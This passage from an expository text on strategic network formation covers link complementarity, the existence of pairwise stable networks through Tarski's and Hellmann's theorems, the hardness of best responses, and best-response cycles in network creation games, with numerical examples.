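|---|---|---|---|
| The route s–a–b–t | 0 | +1 | p |
| Each of three sets of four links | 1 | −1 | p² |
| All five links | 2 | +2 | p³ |

The whole bridge counts as +2 because a–b works in both directions, and the bridge with a one-way link in either direction contributes +1. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results again gives p − 3p² + 2p³. When links rarely work, the single route has the largest effect and the interaction is positive. As links become more reliable, the sets with one cycle count for more and the interaction turns negative.

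### When players fail instead of links

*Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (Lombardi, Ciardiello and Liu, 2026) reintroduces unreliability into the connections model. Players first form links and pay for them, and they cannot recover these costs. Each player then survives with probability p, independently of the others, and a player who fails is removed along with all her links. Only survivors benefit, and only from other survivors, with distances measured in the remaining network.

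Failures can reverse the sign of an interaction here too. Suppose Ana is linked with Dev, and Dev with Carla. If nobody ever fails, a link between Ben and Carla makes Ana's link with Ben less valuable, because she can then reach Ben in three steps without it. The interaction is −d³. If players can fail, the link between Ben and Carla also gives Ana a way to reach Carla when Dev is gone. That is worth d² and happens with probability p³(1 − p), while the three-step route to Ben exists with probability p⁴. The interaction is therefore

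p³(1 − p)d² − p⁴d³ = p³d²(1 − p − pd),

which is positive if p is below 1/(1 + d). With d = 0.8, the two links are complements when players survive with a probability below about 0.56, and substitutes when they are more reliable than that.

Lombardi and colleagues then ask which network gives the highest total payoff. For n players, the complete network is optimal if c is at most

p²[d − d² + (1 − p)^(n−2) d²].

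This is what a direct link adds for each of two players who are both already linked to everyone else. The last term covers the case in which everyone else fails and no indirect route is left. The empty network is optimal if c is at least p²d + (n − 2)p³d²/2, and the star is the only optimal network over a range of costs just below that. With four or more players, there is also a range of costs at which every optimal network has more links than the star and fewer than the complete network. At the lower end of this range, the optimal network omits as many links as possible without any player missing more than one. When failures are impossible, there is no such range between the costs at which the complete network is optimal and those at which the star is.

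For four players with p = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the formulas of Lombardi and colleagues give these ranges of c:

| Network | Optimal | Pairwise stable |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | up to 0.08 | up to 0.08 |
| Ring | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.208 |
| Star | 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| Empty | from 0.28 | from 0.20 |

A link between two players who have no others is worth 0.20 to each before costs, but in the ring it is worth 0.208. The extra 0.008 comes from the positive interaction between Ana's link with Ben and Ben's link with Carla, and it keeps the ring stable at link costs slightly above 0.20.

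When the link cost c is between 0.20 and 0.28, the star is optimal but not stable. The player at its centre pays for every link and receives only p²d = 0.20 from each, although the links also connect the other players to one another. At c = 0.24, the four players would gain 0.24 in total from a star, but the central player would cut her links. Lombardi and colleagues prove that for any group of three or more players, there is a range of link costs at which no optimal network is pairwise stable.

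They also prove that some pairwise stable network exists at every link cost, whatever p and d are. Since interactions in this model can have either sign, the proof does not rely on complementarity. It uses networks in which players form groups of equal size, with one smaller group if the numbers don't divide evenly, and each player links with everyone outside her group. The four networks in the table are of this kind, with groups of one, two, three and four. The ranges of costs at which these networks are stable meet or overlap from one group size to the next, so together they cover every cost.

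## What complementary links guarantee, and where the proof stops

Lombardi and colleagues proved that their model always has a stable network by finding one for every link cost. When no interaction between links is negative, a general theorem guarantees that a stable network exists, so there is no need to find one for each cost. The idea behind the theorem comes from supermodular games.

### Supermodular games

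Donald Topkis introduced these games in 1979, and Xavier Vives showed how useful they were in industrial economics. A player's incentive to raise one of her choices never falls when she raises another or when other players raise theirs. The two price-setting firms with demand 10 − 2p₁ + p₂ are an example, since firm 1's best price, (10 + p₂)/4, rises with firm 2's price.

In a supermodular game, a player's best response never falls when the other players choose higher. Suppose a player prefers a high choice to a low one while the others choose low. If the others switch to high, her gain from choosing high instead of low grows or stays the same, so she still prefers high. If she makes several choices, raising one gives her no reason to lower another. If she has several best responses, the result holds for the largest and the smallest.

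An equilibrium then exists by a theorem that Tarski (1955) proved in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*. The theorem applies to complete lattices, which are ordered sets in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The prices from 0 to 5 form a complete lattice. So do the networks on a given set of players, ordered so that one network is higher than another when it contains all of the other's links. If a function f from a complete lattice to itself preserves the order, so that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), then f has a fixed point, an element x with f(x) = x, and its fixed points include a largest and a smallest.

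If the lattice is finite, the proof is short. The lowest element, b, satisfies f(b) ≥ b because nothing is lower. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(b)) ≥ f(b), and each further application moves up or stays put. Because the lattice is finite, the sequence must eventually stay put, which means it has reached a fixed point. Any other fixed point y satisfies b ≤ y, so f(b) ≤ f(y) = y, and the sequence never rises above y. The fixed point it reaches is therefore the smallest. Starting at the highest element and moving down leads to the largest.

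If f maps everyone's choices to the best responses to them, a fixed point of f is a Nash equilibrium. The argument doesn't require choices to vary smoothly, so it also covers yes-or-no choices such as whether to form a link. In their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) count this among the argument's main attractions.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, showed that the smallest and largest equilibria of any supermodular game are also the smallest and largest strategies left after players repeatedly rule out those that are always worse than another. Suppose the two firms can charge any price from 0 to 5. Each firm's best price is then between 2.5 and 3.75 whatever its competitor charges, and any price outside that range earns less than the nearest end of it. If both firms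 reason this way, their best prices must be between 3.125 and 3.4375. Further rounds narrow the range to the only equilibrium, 10/3. Under a wide variety of learning rules, players who adapt to each other's past play also end up between the smallest and largest equilibria.

If an outside change makes higher choices more attractive to every player, the smallest and largest equilibria each rise or stay the same. Vives and Vravosinos add that, after such a change, best responses starting from any old equilibrium lead to a new one at least as high. If every player benefits when others choose higher, everyone likes the largest equilibrium at least as much as any other.

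However, Milgrom and Roberts warn that the range can be too wide to be useful. In some games, the lowest and highest possible choices are both equilibria.

### Stable networks as fixed points

Since the empty network is always a Nash equilibrium outcome under mutual consent, what needs a proof is that some network is pairwise stable. Miyauchi (2016), in *Structural estimation of pairwise stable networks with nonnegative externality*, describes stable networks as the fixed points of a mapping, which makes Tarski's theorem applicable. One such mapping takes a network g and returns all the links that both players would want, given the rest of g:

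V(g) = the set of links ij with mᵢ(ij, g) ≥ 0 and mⱼ(ij, g) ≥ 0.

If V(g) = g, both players want each link that exists, and at least one of the two players objects to each link that doesn't, so the network is pairwise stable. The converse also holds if nobody is ever indifferent about a link.

If payoffs are convex in own links and have strategic complements, adding links to a network never lowers the marginal value of any link to the two players it joins. If both players want a link, they therefore still want it after other links are added. V therefore preserves the order and has a smallest and a largest fixed point. Miyauchi proves that the stable networks form a complete lattice when links do not reduce each other's value. So for any two stable networks, there is a smallest stable network that contains both and a largest one contained in both.

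In Goyal and Joshi's public-good payoff, which meets both conditions, link ij is worth 4.5 + nᵢ + 2nⱼ − c to player i, where nᵢ and nⱼ leave out ij itself. With three players and c = 6, the values are:

| Network | Value of each existing link | Value of a missing link | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | −1.5 to both players | yes |
| One link | −1.5 to both players | −0.5 to the linked player, 0.5 to the other | no |
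| Path of two links | 0.5 to the end player, −0.5 to the middle player | 1.5 to both players | no |
| Complete | 1.5 to both players | – | yes |

The smallest stable network is the empty one and the largest is the complete one, so the bounds don't rule out any network here. The results on parameter changes and welfare are still informative. If a subsidy reduces c from 6 to 4, every link has a positive value in every network, and only the complete network is stable. When the subsidy ends, the complete network remains stable, so a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect. All three players are better off, since each gets 10.5 in the complete network and 2.5 in the empty one.

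### Hellmann's proof, one link at a time

Applying V revises all links at once, whereas pairwise stability concerns changes to single links. Hellmann therefore takes a different approach in the 2009 working paper, starting from a lemma in Jackson and Watts's *The Existence of Pairwise Stable Networks* (2001).

Jackson and Watts's lemma is that every network formation game has a pairwise stable network or a closed cycle. An improving path is a sequence of networks in which each step either removes a link that one of its two players is better off without, or adds a link that makes one of them better off and the other no worse off. A network is pairwise stable exactly when no improving path leaves it. A cycle is an improving path that returns to its starting point, and it is closed if no improving path leads out of it.

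To see why, take for each network the set of networks that improving paths lead to, including the network itself. Pick a network g for which this set is as small as possible, and suppose an improving path leads from g to h. Everything within reach of h is also within reach of g, so h's set is contained in g's. Since no set is smaller than g's, the two sets are the same, and some improving path leads from h back to g. If g's set contains only g, then g is stable. Otherwise, improving paths lead from any network in the set to any other, but never out of it, so the set is a closed cycle.

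Hellmann's theorem rules out closed cycles when payoffs are convex in own links and have strategic complements. A network is deletion-proof if no player gains by cutting one of her links. The empty network is deletion-proof because it has no links to cut.

1. Every closed cycle contains a deletion-proof network. From any network in the cycle, players can keep cutting links that somebody doesn't want until no such link is left. These cuts form an improving path, which by assumption can't leave the cycle.
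2. If a network is deletion-proof and two players add a link that they want, the new network is also deletion-proof. The new link has a marginal value of at least zero to both of them. The marginal values of the old links were at least zero, and the new link doesn't lower them, because of convexity for the two players who added it and because of strategic complements for everyone else.
3. Once an improving path has reached a deletion-proof network, it can only add links from then on. It can't return to a network with fewer links, so no cycle contains a deletion-proof network.

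The first and third steps together rule out closed cycles, so by the lemma a stable network exists. The second step also gives a way to find one, which is to start with no links and add links that both players want until none remain. With n players this takes at most n(n − 1)/2 additions. In the 2013 article, Hellmann reaches the same conclusion from conditions on the signs of marginal values alone.

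The theorem guarantees only pairwise stability, which is a limitation when payoffs are convex. In the public-good example with c = 7.2, each link in the complete network has a marginal value of 0.3, so no player wants to cut just one. But a player who cuts both of her links raises her payoff from 8.1 to 8.5, because after the first cut her remaining link is worth −0.7 to her. The complete network is therefore pairwise stable but not pairwise Nash stable.

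In a stable network built up from the empty one, no player can gain by cutting several of her links at once. Her loss equals the total value the links would add if she restored them in the order in which they first formed. Each restored link would join a network that contains at least all the links present when it first formed, so it would be worth at least as much to her as it was then, which was zero or more. Convexity in own links and strategic complements therefore also guarantee that a pairwise Nash stable network exists.

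If several networks are stable, the one that an improving path reaches depends on who moves first. When c = 6 and two links connect three players in a line, the middle player may cut one link, after which the other is also cut, or the two end players may link first and complete the network. Jackson and Watts (2002), in *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks*, add a small probability that a link appears or disappears by mistake. They find that the network can then spend most of its time in an inefficient state even though an efficient one is stable.

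The public-good example is such a case. One mistaken deletion turns the complete network into a path, and the players may then cut links until none are left. If a link is added to the empty network by mistake, the two players cut it again, and the remaining pair wants to link only after a second mistake. When mistakes are rare, a change that needs two of them is far less likely than a change that needs one. The network is therefore empty almost all the time, although everyone would get more than four times as much in the complete network.

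### What fails when interactions change sign

In the connections model with three players, d = 0.8 and c = 0.5, each link is worth 0.30 to each of its two players in the empty network and −0.34 in the complete one. So V(g) contains all three links when g is empty and none when g is complete. If the players revise all links at once, they alternate forever between the empty and complete networks. If they start from a single link, they move to the complete network and then alternate in the same way.

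Yet stable networks exist. In the path Ana–Ben–Carla, both links have positive marginal values and the missing link is worth −0.34 to Ana and Carla, so V returns the same path. With Tarski's argument, we would reach this fixed point by moving up from the empty network, but here the first step adds all three links and skips the path.

The only stable networks are the three such paths, one with each player in the middle. None of them contains another, so there is no largest or smallest stable network. If V preserved the order, then for any two of these paths some stable network would contain both. Only the complete network does, and it is not stable.

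Responses to a change in costs also become harder to predict. Suppose the network is the path Ana–Ben–Carla, and the cost of a link between Ana and Carla falls to 0.1 for each of them. That link is now worth 0.8 − 0.64 − 0.1 = 0.06 to each, so they form it. In the resulting triangle, Ben's links with Ana and Carla are each worth −0.34 to both players involved. One of these links disappears, which makes the other worth keeping. Lowering the cost of one link has led to the loss of another, which can't happen if links are complements and players start from a stable network.

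Hellmann's argument fails at its second step, and an example of exchange shows that there may then be no stable network. The example appears in Jackson's *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks* (2001) and comes from his work with Watts. There are four or more players, and each receives one unit of one of two goods, with an equal chance of either. A player who ends up with x units of one good and y of the other gets xy, so she needs some of both. Players connected by a path trade with each other at market prices.

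A player with one partner has an even chance that their goods differ. If they do, each ends up with half a unit of both goods, which is worth 1/4, so her expected benefit is 1/8, or 12/96. The expected benefit is 16/96 with two partners and 18/96 with three. A link costs each of its two players 5/96.

Start with the pairs 12 and 34. This network is deletion-proof, because each link has a marginal value of 7 to both of its players. But the players now go round in a circle:

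| Network | Next change | Payoffs of those who make it |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 34 | Players 2 and 3 add 23 | both rise from 7 to 8 |
| 12, 23, 34 | Player 3 cuts 34 | rises from 8 to 11 |
| 12, 23 | Player 2 cuts 23 | rises from 6 to 7 |
| 12 | Players 3 and 4 add 34 | both rise from 0 to 7 |

The first change would be harmless if links were complements. Before it, link 34 is worth 7 to player 3. After it, player 4 is only a third trading partner, who adds 2 and costs 5, so the link is worth −3 and player 3 would gain by cutting it. The network was deletion-proof until the players added a link they wanted.

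No other network is stable either. If a group of connected players has more links than it needs to stay connected, someone can cut a link and save its cost without losing a partner. If a group of three or more has no spare links, some member has only one link. The player at the other end of that link loses at most 16 − 12 = 4 by cutting it and saves 5. The remaining networks contain only pairs and single players, but two single players would link up, and two pairs would join.

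The interactions in this example switch sign much as they do in the connections model. For Ana, the interaction between links 12 and 23 is 16 − 12 = 4 when link 13 is absent, because Ben connects her to a second trading partner. When link 13 is present, the interaction is −4, because link 23 gives her another route to someone she can already trade with.

A switch in sign therefore removes the guarantee of a stable network, but one may still exist for particular payoffs. The symmetric connections model always has one: the complete network if c is at most d − d², the star if c is between d − d² and d, and the empty network if c is above d. We have to check this from the payoffs, because no theorem about complements establishes it.

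The second step also holds in a case Hellmann considers, where a player's marginal values don't depend on links between others and she doesn't care whom she links with. All the links she has at a given time then have the same marginal value, however her own links affect one another's value. If the last link she added is worth keeping, so are all the others. Adding wanted links therefore again leads from one deletion-proof network to another, and a stable network exists.

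### Substitutes alone do not guarantee a stable network

A stable network may not exist even when every interaction is negative, so mixed signs are not the only source of trouble. Hellmann shows this with a three-player example. Everyone gets 0 in the empty network and −1 in the complete one. With one link, the two linked players get 2 each and the third gets 1. With two links, the player in the middle gets 3, one end player gets 2, and the other gets 0.

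Which end player gets 0 depends on who is in the middle. Ana is content at the end of a path if Ben is in the middle, but not if Carla is. Ben is content only with Carla in the middle, and Carla only with Ana. The payoffs in the six networks with one or two links, and the changes they lead to, are:

| Network | Ana | Ben | Carla | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Ana and Carla add 13 |
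| 12, 13 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Ben cuts 12 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Ben and Carla add 23 |
| 13, 23 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Ana cuts 13 |
| 23 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Ana and Ben add 12 |
| 12, 23 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Carla cuts 23 |

The last change returns the players to the first network. Each change raises the payoff of everyone who makes it by 1. No one has another improving change in any of the six networks, so the cycle is closed. The other two networks are not stable either, since in the empty network any two players gain 2 each by linking, and in the complete network every player gains by cutting a link.

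All interactions in these payoffs are negative. For Ana, link 12 is worth 2 on its own, 1 with one other link and −1 with both. Link 13 is worth 2 to her on its own, 1 with link 12, −1 with link 23 and −3 with both. The other two players have the same values with the names changed round.

If all links are substitutes, more links in g mean fewer links in V(g), so V reverses the order. Applying V twice preserves the order, so Tarski's theorem guarantees a network with V(V(g)) = g. That network need not be stable, because V may alternate between it and another network. In Hellmann's example, V takes the empty network to the complete one and back, so both satisfy V(V(g)) = g but neither is stable.

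It matters too that links are either present or absent. *On the Existence of Pairwise Stable Weighted Networks* proves that a stable network exists if links can vary in strength and payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave.

### No stable network inside another

Concavity in own links and strategic substitutes do restrict which networks can be stable together. Hellmann proves that under these two conditions, and if no player is ever indifferent about one of her links, no stable network contains another. (The working paper's abstract has "strategic complements" here, but the theorem and its proof use substitutes.)

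Suppose g and h are both stable, and h contains all of g's links and at least one more, ij. Since h is stable, the marginal value of ij in h is at least zero for both i and j. g has no links that h lacks, so under substitutes ij is worth at least as much to them in g. By assumption its value isn't zero, so both players would gain by adding ij to g, which contradicts the stability of g. Therefore, if the empty or the complete network is stable, it is the only stable network.

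Several networks can still be stable without any of them containing another. In another model by Goyal and Joshi, friends divide their time equally, and player i, who has nᵢ friends, gets √nᵢ plus 1/nⱼ for each friend j. Suppose there are three players and each friendship also costs each of the two friends 1. A first friendship is worth 1 to both players. In a path of two links, each link is worth 0.5 to the end player and 0.41 to the middle one, while the missing link would be worth −0.09 to each end player. The stable networks are again the three paths.

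The connections model doesn't always have this property. With d = 0.5 and c = 0.55, the ring of five players is stable. The empty network, which the ring contains, is also stable because no two players would form a first link.

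## Why best responses are hard to compute and can run in circles

Even if a stable network exists, we still need to ask how to recognise one, how a player finds her best set of links, and whether players who adjust their links in turn ever reach one. Negative interactions between a player's own links make stability easier to check, but they can make her best set of links very hard to find.

### Checking one link at a time

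Checking whether a network is pairwise stable takes few comparisons. Twenty players form 190 pairs, and each pair has two marginal values to check, for a total of 380. Pairwise Nash stability also requires that no player gain by cutting several links at once, and a player with 19 links can cut 524,287 different groups of them.

If payoffs are concave in own links, checking single cuts is enough, because a group of links is worth at least the sum of its members' marginal values. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç worked out how far one can weaken that inequality. Let L be a group of player i's links in network g. Their condition, α-submodularity, requires a number α ≥ 0 such that

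uᵢ(g) − uᵢ(g − L) ≥ α Σ mᵢ(ij, g), summing over the links ij in L,

for every player i and every such group L in every pairwise stable network g. They prove that the pairwise stable networks and the pairwise Nash stable networks coincide if and only if this condition holds.

In a pairwise stable network, no marginal value on the right-hand side is negative, so the condition implies that no group of links is worth cutting. When α = 0, the condition is equivalent to that conclusion, so the theorem nearly restates the definitions. The theorem is useful because the inequality with α = 1 is often easy to verify from a payoff formula.

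In one model of information transmission, each neighbour has a factor between 0 and 1, and a player's benefit is 1 minus the product of its neighbours' factors. If every factor is 0.5, a first link adds 0.5 before costs, a second adds 0.25 and a third adds 0.125. A player with three links loses 0.125 by cutting any one of them but 0.875 by cutting all three, so if cutting any single link doesn't make the player better off, cutting several at once doesn't either.

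Under convexity this reasoning can fail. Suppose a player gets 0 with no links, −1 with either of two links alone and −0.5 with both. The interaction of the links is −0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1.5, so the payoff is convex. If she has both links, cutting one lowers her payoff by 0.5, but cutting both raises it by 0.5. The condition would require −0.5 ≥ α(0.5 + 0.5), which no α ≥ 0 satisfies. Other convex payoffs do satisfy the condition. If she got 0 with no links, 1 with one and 3 with both, it would hold with α = 0.75, and she would keep both.

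Convexity in own links therefore helps guarantee that a stable network exists, but it makes single-link checks unreliable. Under concavity those checks are reliable, but a stable network may not exist, as Hellmann's three-player example showed.

Pairwise Nash stability also assumes that two players coordinate on any link they both want. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç use Myerson's notion of proper equilibrium to show when this assumption is unnecessary. In a proper equilibrium, each player allows for small mistakes by the others, and mistakes that would lower a player's own payoff more are far less likely. Suppose Ana and Ben both want a link but neither names the other. Ben would lose nothing by mistakenly adding Ana to the players he names, so this is by far the most likely of the mistakes that would let their link form, and it gives Ana a reason to name him.

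Every network produced by a proper equilibrium without randomised choices is pairwise Nash stable, provided that no player is indifferent to any change in her own links. The converse needs a further condition. A player who would reject each of the new links that others want with her must not gain by accepting several of them together, even if she cuts some of her existing links at the same time.

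### Finding the best set of links

A player with 30 possible partners has more than a billion sets of links to choose from, but she doesn't need to compare them all if her payoff is supermodular in her own links. In 1981, Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver proved that an algorithm can minimise any submodular function of sets in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of elements. The same algorithm can maximise a supermodular payoff, because the negative of a supermodular function is submodular.

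A special case shows how this is possible. Suppose each link has a cost, and some pairs of links bring a bonus if both are present. The corresponding flow network has an arc from the source s to each bonus, with capacity equal to the bonus, and an arc from each link to the sink t, with capacity equal to the link's cost. Arcs of unlimited capacity lead from each bonus to the two links it requires. The player's highest payoff is then the sum of all bonuses minus the maximum flow from s to t.

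In the example with payoffs 0, −1 and −0.5, each link costs 1 and having both adds a bonus of 1.5. The maximum flow is 1.5, so the best payoff is 0, which she gets by having no links. With a bonus of 2.5, the two links could absorb a flow of only 2, so the best payoff would be 0.5, from having both. A player who started with no links and considered one at a time would never find this, because the first link alone loses 1.

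This also gives a way to check pairwise Nash stability under convexity. For each player, one computes the best subset of her existing links and compares it with the full set, instead of checking every group of links she could cut.

There is no equally general method for concave payoffs, and the standard example is the network creation game that Alex Fabrikant and colleagues introduced in 2003. Any player can buy a link with any other at a price c, without the other's consent, and everyone can then use it. A player's cost is

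c × (number of links she buys) + the sum of her distances to all other players,

and it is infinite if she can't reach someone. Her own links are substitutes, since a shortest path from her to another player starts with only one of them.

The lecture slides *Local Connection Game* (2024) prove that computing a best response in this game is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large class of other problems for which no fast method is known. The proof starts from one of these, the dominating set problem, which involves finding the smallest group of players such that everyone outside the group is linked to someone in it.

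1. Take any network of n players and let Ana join it, with no links yet and a price c between 1 and 2.
2. Suppose her plan leaves someone at a distance of 3 or more. A link with that player would save her at least 2 and cost less than 2, so the plan isn't the best one.
3. In her best plan, everyone is therefore at distance 1 or 2. This means that the players she links with form a dominating set.
4. If she links with k players, she pays ck for the links, and her distances add up to k + 2(n − k). Her total cost is 2n + (c − 1)k.
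5. Since c is greater than 1, the cost increases with k. Her best response is to link with a smallest dominating set.

A method that quickly computed Ana's best response in every network would therefore also find smallest dominating sets quickly.

For example, suppose six players stand in a ring and c = 1.5. Two players on opposite sides dominate the ring, and linking with them costs Ana 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 13. If she has links with players 1, 3 and 5 instead, her cost is 13.5. Cutting one of these links or adding a fourth would raise it to 14, and cutting several or replacing one with another wouldn't lower it. To get to 13, she has to cut two links and add another at the same time, for instance by giving up her links with 3 and 5 for one with 4. Concavity means that she can judge joint cuts from single cuts, but that isn't enough to find the best combination of cuts and additions.

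With six possible partners, Ana can compare all 64 plans. The hardness result concerns methods that must work in every large network, and many particular networks may be easy. Requiring mutual consent doesn't remove the problem in general, since Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç point out that a best response in Myerson's game is also NP-hard to compute. Checking the single-link changes that pairwise stability considers takes only polynomial time.

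### The trading example as a chase between two players

Even players who can compute their best changes may go on adjusting forever, as in the trading example of Jackson and Watts, which has no pairwise stable network. The payoffs in Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, show what keeps the players moving. Link 12 is present throughout the cycle, so the four networks differ only in links 23 and 34:

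| Links besides 12 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 and 3 add 23 |
| 23 and 34 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 13 | 3 cuts 34 |
| 23 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 2 cuts 23 |
| none | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 and 4 add 34 |

Link 23 is worth 8 − 7 = 1 to player 2 if link 34 is present and 6 − 7 = −1 if it is absent, so the two links are complements for player 2, with an interaction of 2. They are substitutes for player 3, with an interaction of −10, because adding 23 lowers the value of 34 to player 3 from 7 to −3. Player 3 always wants link 23 and player 4 always wants link 34, so the cycle depends only on player 2's decision about 23 and player 3's decision about 34.

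Player 2 wants link 23 to exist exactly when link 34 does, and player 3 wants 34 to exist exactly when 23 doesn't. This has the same structure as matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so whatever they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side.

The changes also depend on players not looking ahead. Player 2 gains 1 by adding link 23, but once player 3 cuts link 34, player 2 has 6, less than the original 7. If player 2 foresaw this, the link would not form and the two pairs could last. Jackson considers short-sighted behaviour reasonable in large networks, where players can hardly predict each other's reactions. He also cites experiments by Pantz and Ziegelmeyer, who found little sign of forward-looking behaviour even in settings designed to encourage it, though short-sightedness did not explain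 a fair amount of behaviour either.

### Best responses that miss a stable network

Unlike the trading example, the network creation game has a stable network, but best responses can still run in circles. *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation* (Kawald and Lenzner, 2012) gives a cycle of best responses for seven players that works at any link price c between 7 and 8. With c = 7.5, the players start in a line from 1 to 7. Player 7 has bought link 67, player 3 has bought link 23, and player 6 has bought none.

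| Move | Cost to the player who moves, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Player 7 replaces 67 with 37 | 28.5 | 22.5 |
| Player 6 buys 26 | 19 | 18.5 |
| Player 3 cuts 23 | 16.5 | 16 |
| Player 7 replaces 37 with 67 | 28.5 | 22.5 |
| Player 3 buys 23 | 19 | 18.5 |
| Player 6 cuts 26 | 16.5 | 16 |

The last move restores the original line. Each move is a best response even if the player can change all her own links at once, so the cycle isn't caused by players choosing badly or being limited to partial changes.

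Players 3, 4, 5 and 6 stay connected in a line throughout, and player 1 stays linked with player 2. The line's connection to player 2 switches between players 3 and 6, as does player 7's link. When player 7 is linked with 3, buying link 26 shortens player 6's distances by a total of 8: by 3 each to players 1 and 2, and by 1 each to players 3 and 7. When player 7 is linked with 6, link 26 doesn't bring player 7 any closer, so the total reduction is only 7. At a price of 7.5, player 6 therefore wants a link with player 2 only while player 7 is linked with 3. Likewise, player 3 wants one only while player 7 is linked with 6. Player 7 prefers to link with whichever of them is linked with player 2, but doing so removes that player's reason to keep the link with player 2.

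At this price, a star is stable, and *Local Connection Game* shows that it has the lowest total cost of any network whenever the price is 2 or more. With seven players, the star costs 117 in total and the line costs 157, yet the players keep returning to the line.

However, the players don't have to stay in the cycle. In the original line, for instance, player 1 could buy a link with player 5, which would shorten her distances by a total of 10. Kawald and Lenzner could not construct a best-response cycle for this game in which only one player wants to move at each step, so a rule about who moves next may help. But if the only possible links are those of the original line plus 26 and 37, only one player has an improving move in each network in the cycle, and she has only one such move, so no sequence of improving moves leads from the line to a stable network.

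A shorter cycle exists when a player's cost depends on her greatest distance to anyone instead of the sum of her distances. Demaine and colleagues introduced this version in 2007, according to FIB-UPC's lecture slides *Network Games* (2026). In Kawald and Lenzner's example, a link's price is between 1 and 2, and players e and g each decide whether to buy a link to player a. The link reduces e's greatest distance from 4 to 2 if g also has one, but only from 4 to 3 if g has none. So e buys the link when g has one and cuts it when g doesn't. Player g buys when e has no link and cuts when e has one, so the two cycle through four moves, as players 2 and 3 do in the trading example.

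A potential function would rule out such cycles, so neither version of the game has one.

### How often cycles occur

Limiting players' choices prevents cycles in some cases. Kawald and Lenzner consider games in which players can only replace one link with another. If the starting network is a tree, meaning that it is connected but removing any link would disconnect it, every sequence of improving replacements ends, after a number of steps that grows at most with the cube of the number of players. If the network starts with one more link than a tree and only a link's owner can move it, best responses can cycle, and no rule about who moves next can always prevent this.

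Requiring mutual consent doesn't guarantee convergence either. In a version by Corbo and Parkes, a link needs the consent of both players, who split its cost equally. Kawald and Lenzner find best-response cycles there too, and conclude that sharing the cost can make the dynamics worse.

In their simulations, however, every trial ended in a stable network. Because full best responses are NP-hard to compute, players bought, cut or replaced one link at a time, choosing the best such change. They ran 5,000 trials for each combination of network size, initial number of links, price and rule about who moves. With n players, trials took at most 7n steps when costs depended on the sum of distances, and fewer than 8n when costs depended on the greatest distance. Almost all the final networks in the sum-of-distances trials were stars.

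Kawald and Lenzner infer that cycles occur only in a small set of unusual cases. They explain that one player's improvement often makes others worse off, but those players can usually make up for it when their turn comes, and only an intricate sequence of moves brings everyone back to the start. This is plausible for the random starting networks they used, but the evidence is weaker for networks where geography or rules limit who can link with whom, since such limits made the seven-player cycle inescapable. That cycle also requires a price slightly above the number of players, and the simulations tested prices only up to that number.

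## Weaker sign conditions and the networks they predict

Hellmann's 2013 theorem guarantees a stable network if added links never make a player drop a link she wanted. Many payoff functions violate this condition in some networks. One response is to weaken the sign condition and assume instead that players are identical, or that their payoffs depend on only a few features of the network. Such results often predict the shape of stable networks as well as their existence.

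### Payoffs that depend only on numbers of links

Goyal and Joshi (2006), in *Unequal connections*, study identical players whose payoffs depend only on how many links everyone has. In what they call playing the field, player i's payoff is

f(nᵢ, n₋ᵢ) − c·nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of her own links, n₋ᵢ is the number of links between other players and c is the cost of a link. The marginal value of a link is then the same whoever it is with.

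If such a payoff is strictly convex in own links, every pairwise Nash stable network is a dominant group, in which some players are all linked with each other and everyone else has no links. Suppose two players each have at least one link but are not linked with each other. Each finds her last link worth keeping, and by convexity an additional link is worth even more to her, so the two would link.

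Hellmann gives the example of firms that can collaborate to lower their costs before they compete in quantities. Suppose there are three firms, and each collaboration lowers the unit cost of both partners by 1. For a suitable level of demand, firm i sells (6 + 2nᵢ − 2n₋ᵢ)/4 units, and its profit before link costs is the square of that number. The marginal value of a collaboration, also before link costs, is:

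| | The other two firms don't collaborate | The other two firms collaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's first link | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Firm's second link | 2.25 | 1.75 |

A firm's own links are complements, but a link between its rivals is a substitute for them. If a link costs each partner 1.4, the stable networks are the complete network and the three networks with a single link. The firms start out identical and earn 2.25 each without links, so any two of them gain 0.35 each by collaborating. The two partners then earn 2.6 each, and the third firm earns 1. Either partner would gain another 0.85 by also collaborating with the third firm, but the third firm would lose 0.15 because it now sells too little for a lower unit cost to cover the cost of the link.

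The connections model is not of this type, because the value of a link depends on distances. Suppose eight players stand in a ring and d = 0.8. Everyone has two links, yet a new link with the player opposite is worth 0.65 before costs, and one with a player two steps away is worth 0.39.

In Goyal and Joshi's other version, local spillovers, a player's payoff also depends on how many links each of her neighbours has. The marginal value of link ij to player i then has the form

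A(nᵢ) + B(nⱼ) − c,

where nᵢ and nⱼ leave out ij itself. The payoff is convex in own links if A never falls as nᵢ increases, and it has strategic complements if B never falls as nⱼ increases. The public-good payoff has both properties.

Hellmann reports that Goyal and Joshi show that if both properties hold strictly, every pairwise Nash stable network is an interlinked star. In such a network, a central group links with everyone, and the remaining players have no other links. However, some payoffs with these properties also allow other stable networks. Suppose a link is worth 6nᵢ + nⱼ − 3 after costs, and three of four players form a triangle. Each link in the triangle is worth 4, and a player who cut both of hers would lose 2. The fourth player would lose 1 by linking with any of them. The triangle is therefore pairwise Nash stable, but it is a dominant group, not an interlinked star. Both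 shapes are nested split graphs, in which players can be ranked so that each one's neighbours include those of everyone ranked lower, leaving aside the two players being compared.

### Convex payoffs with substitutes

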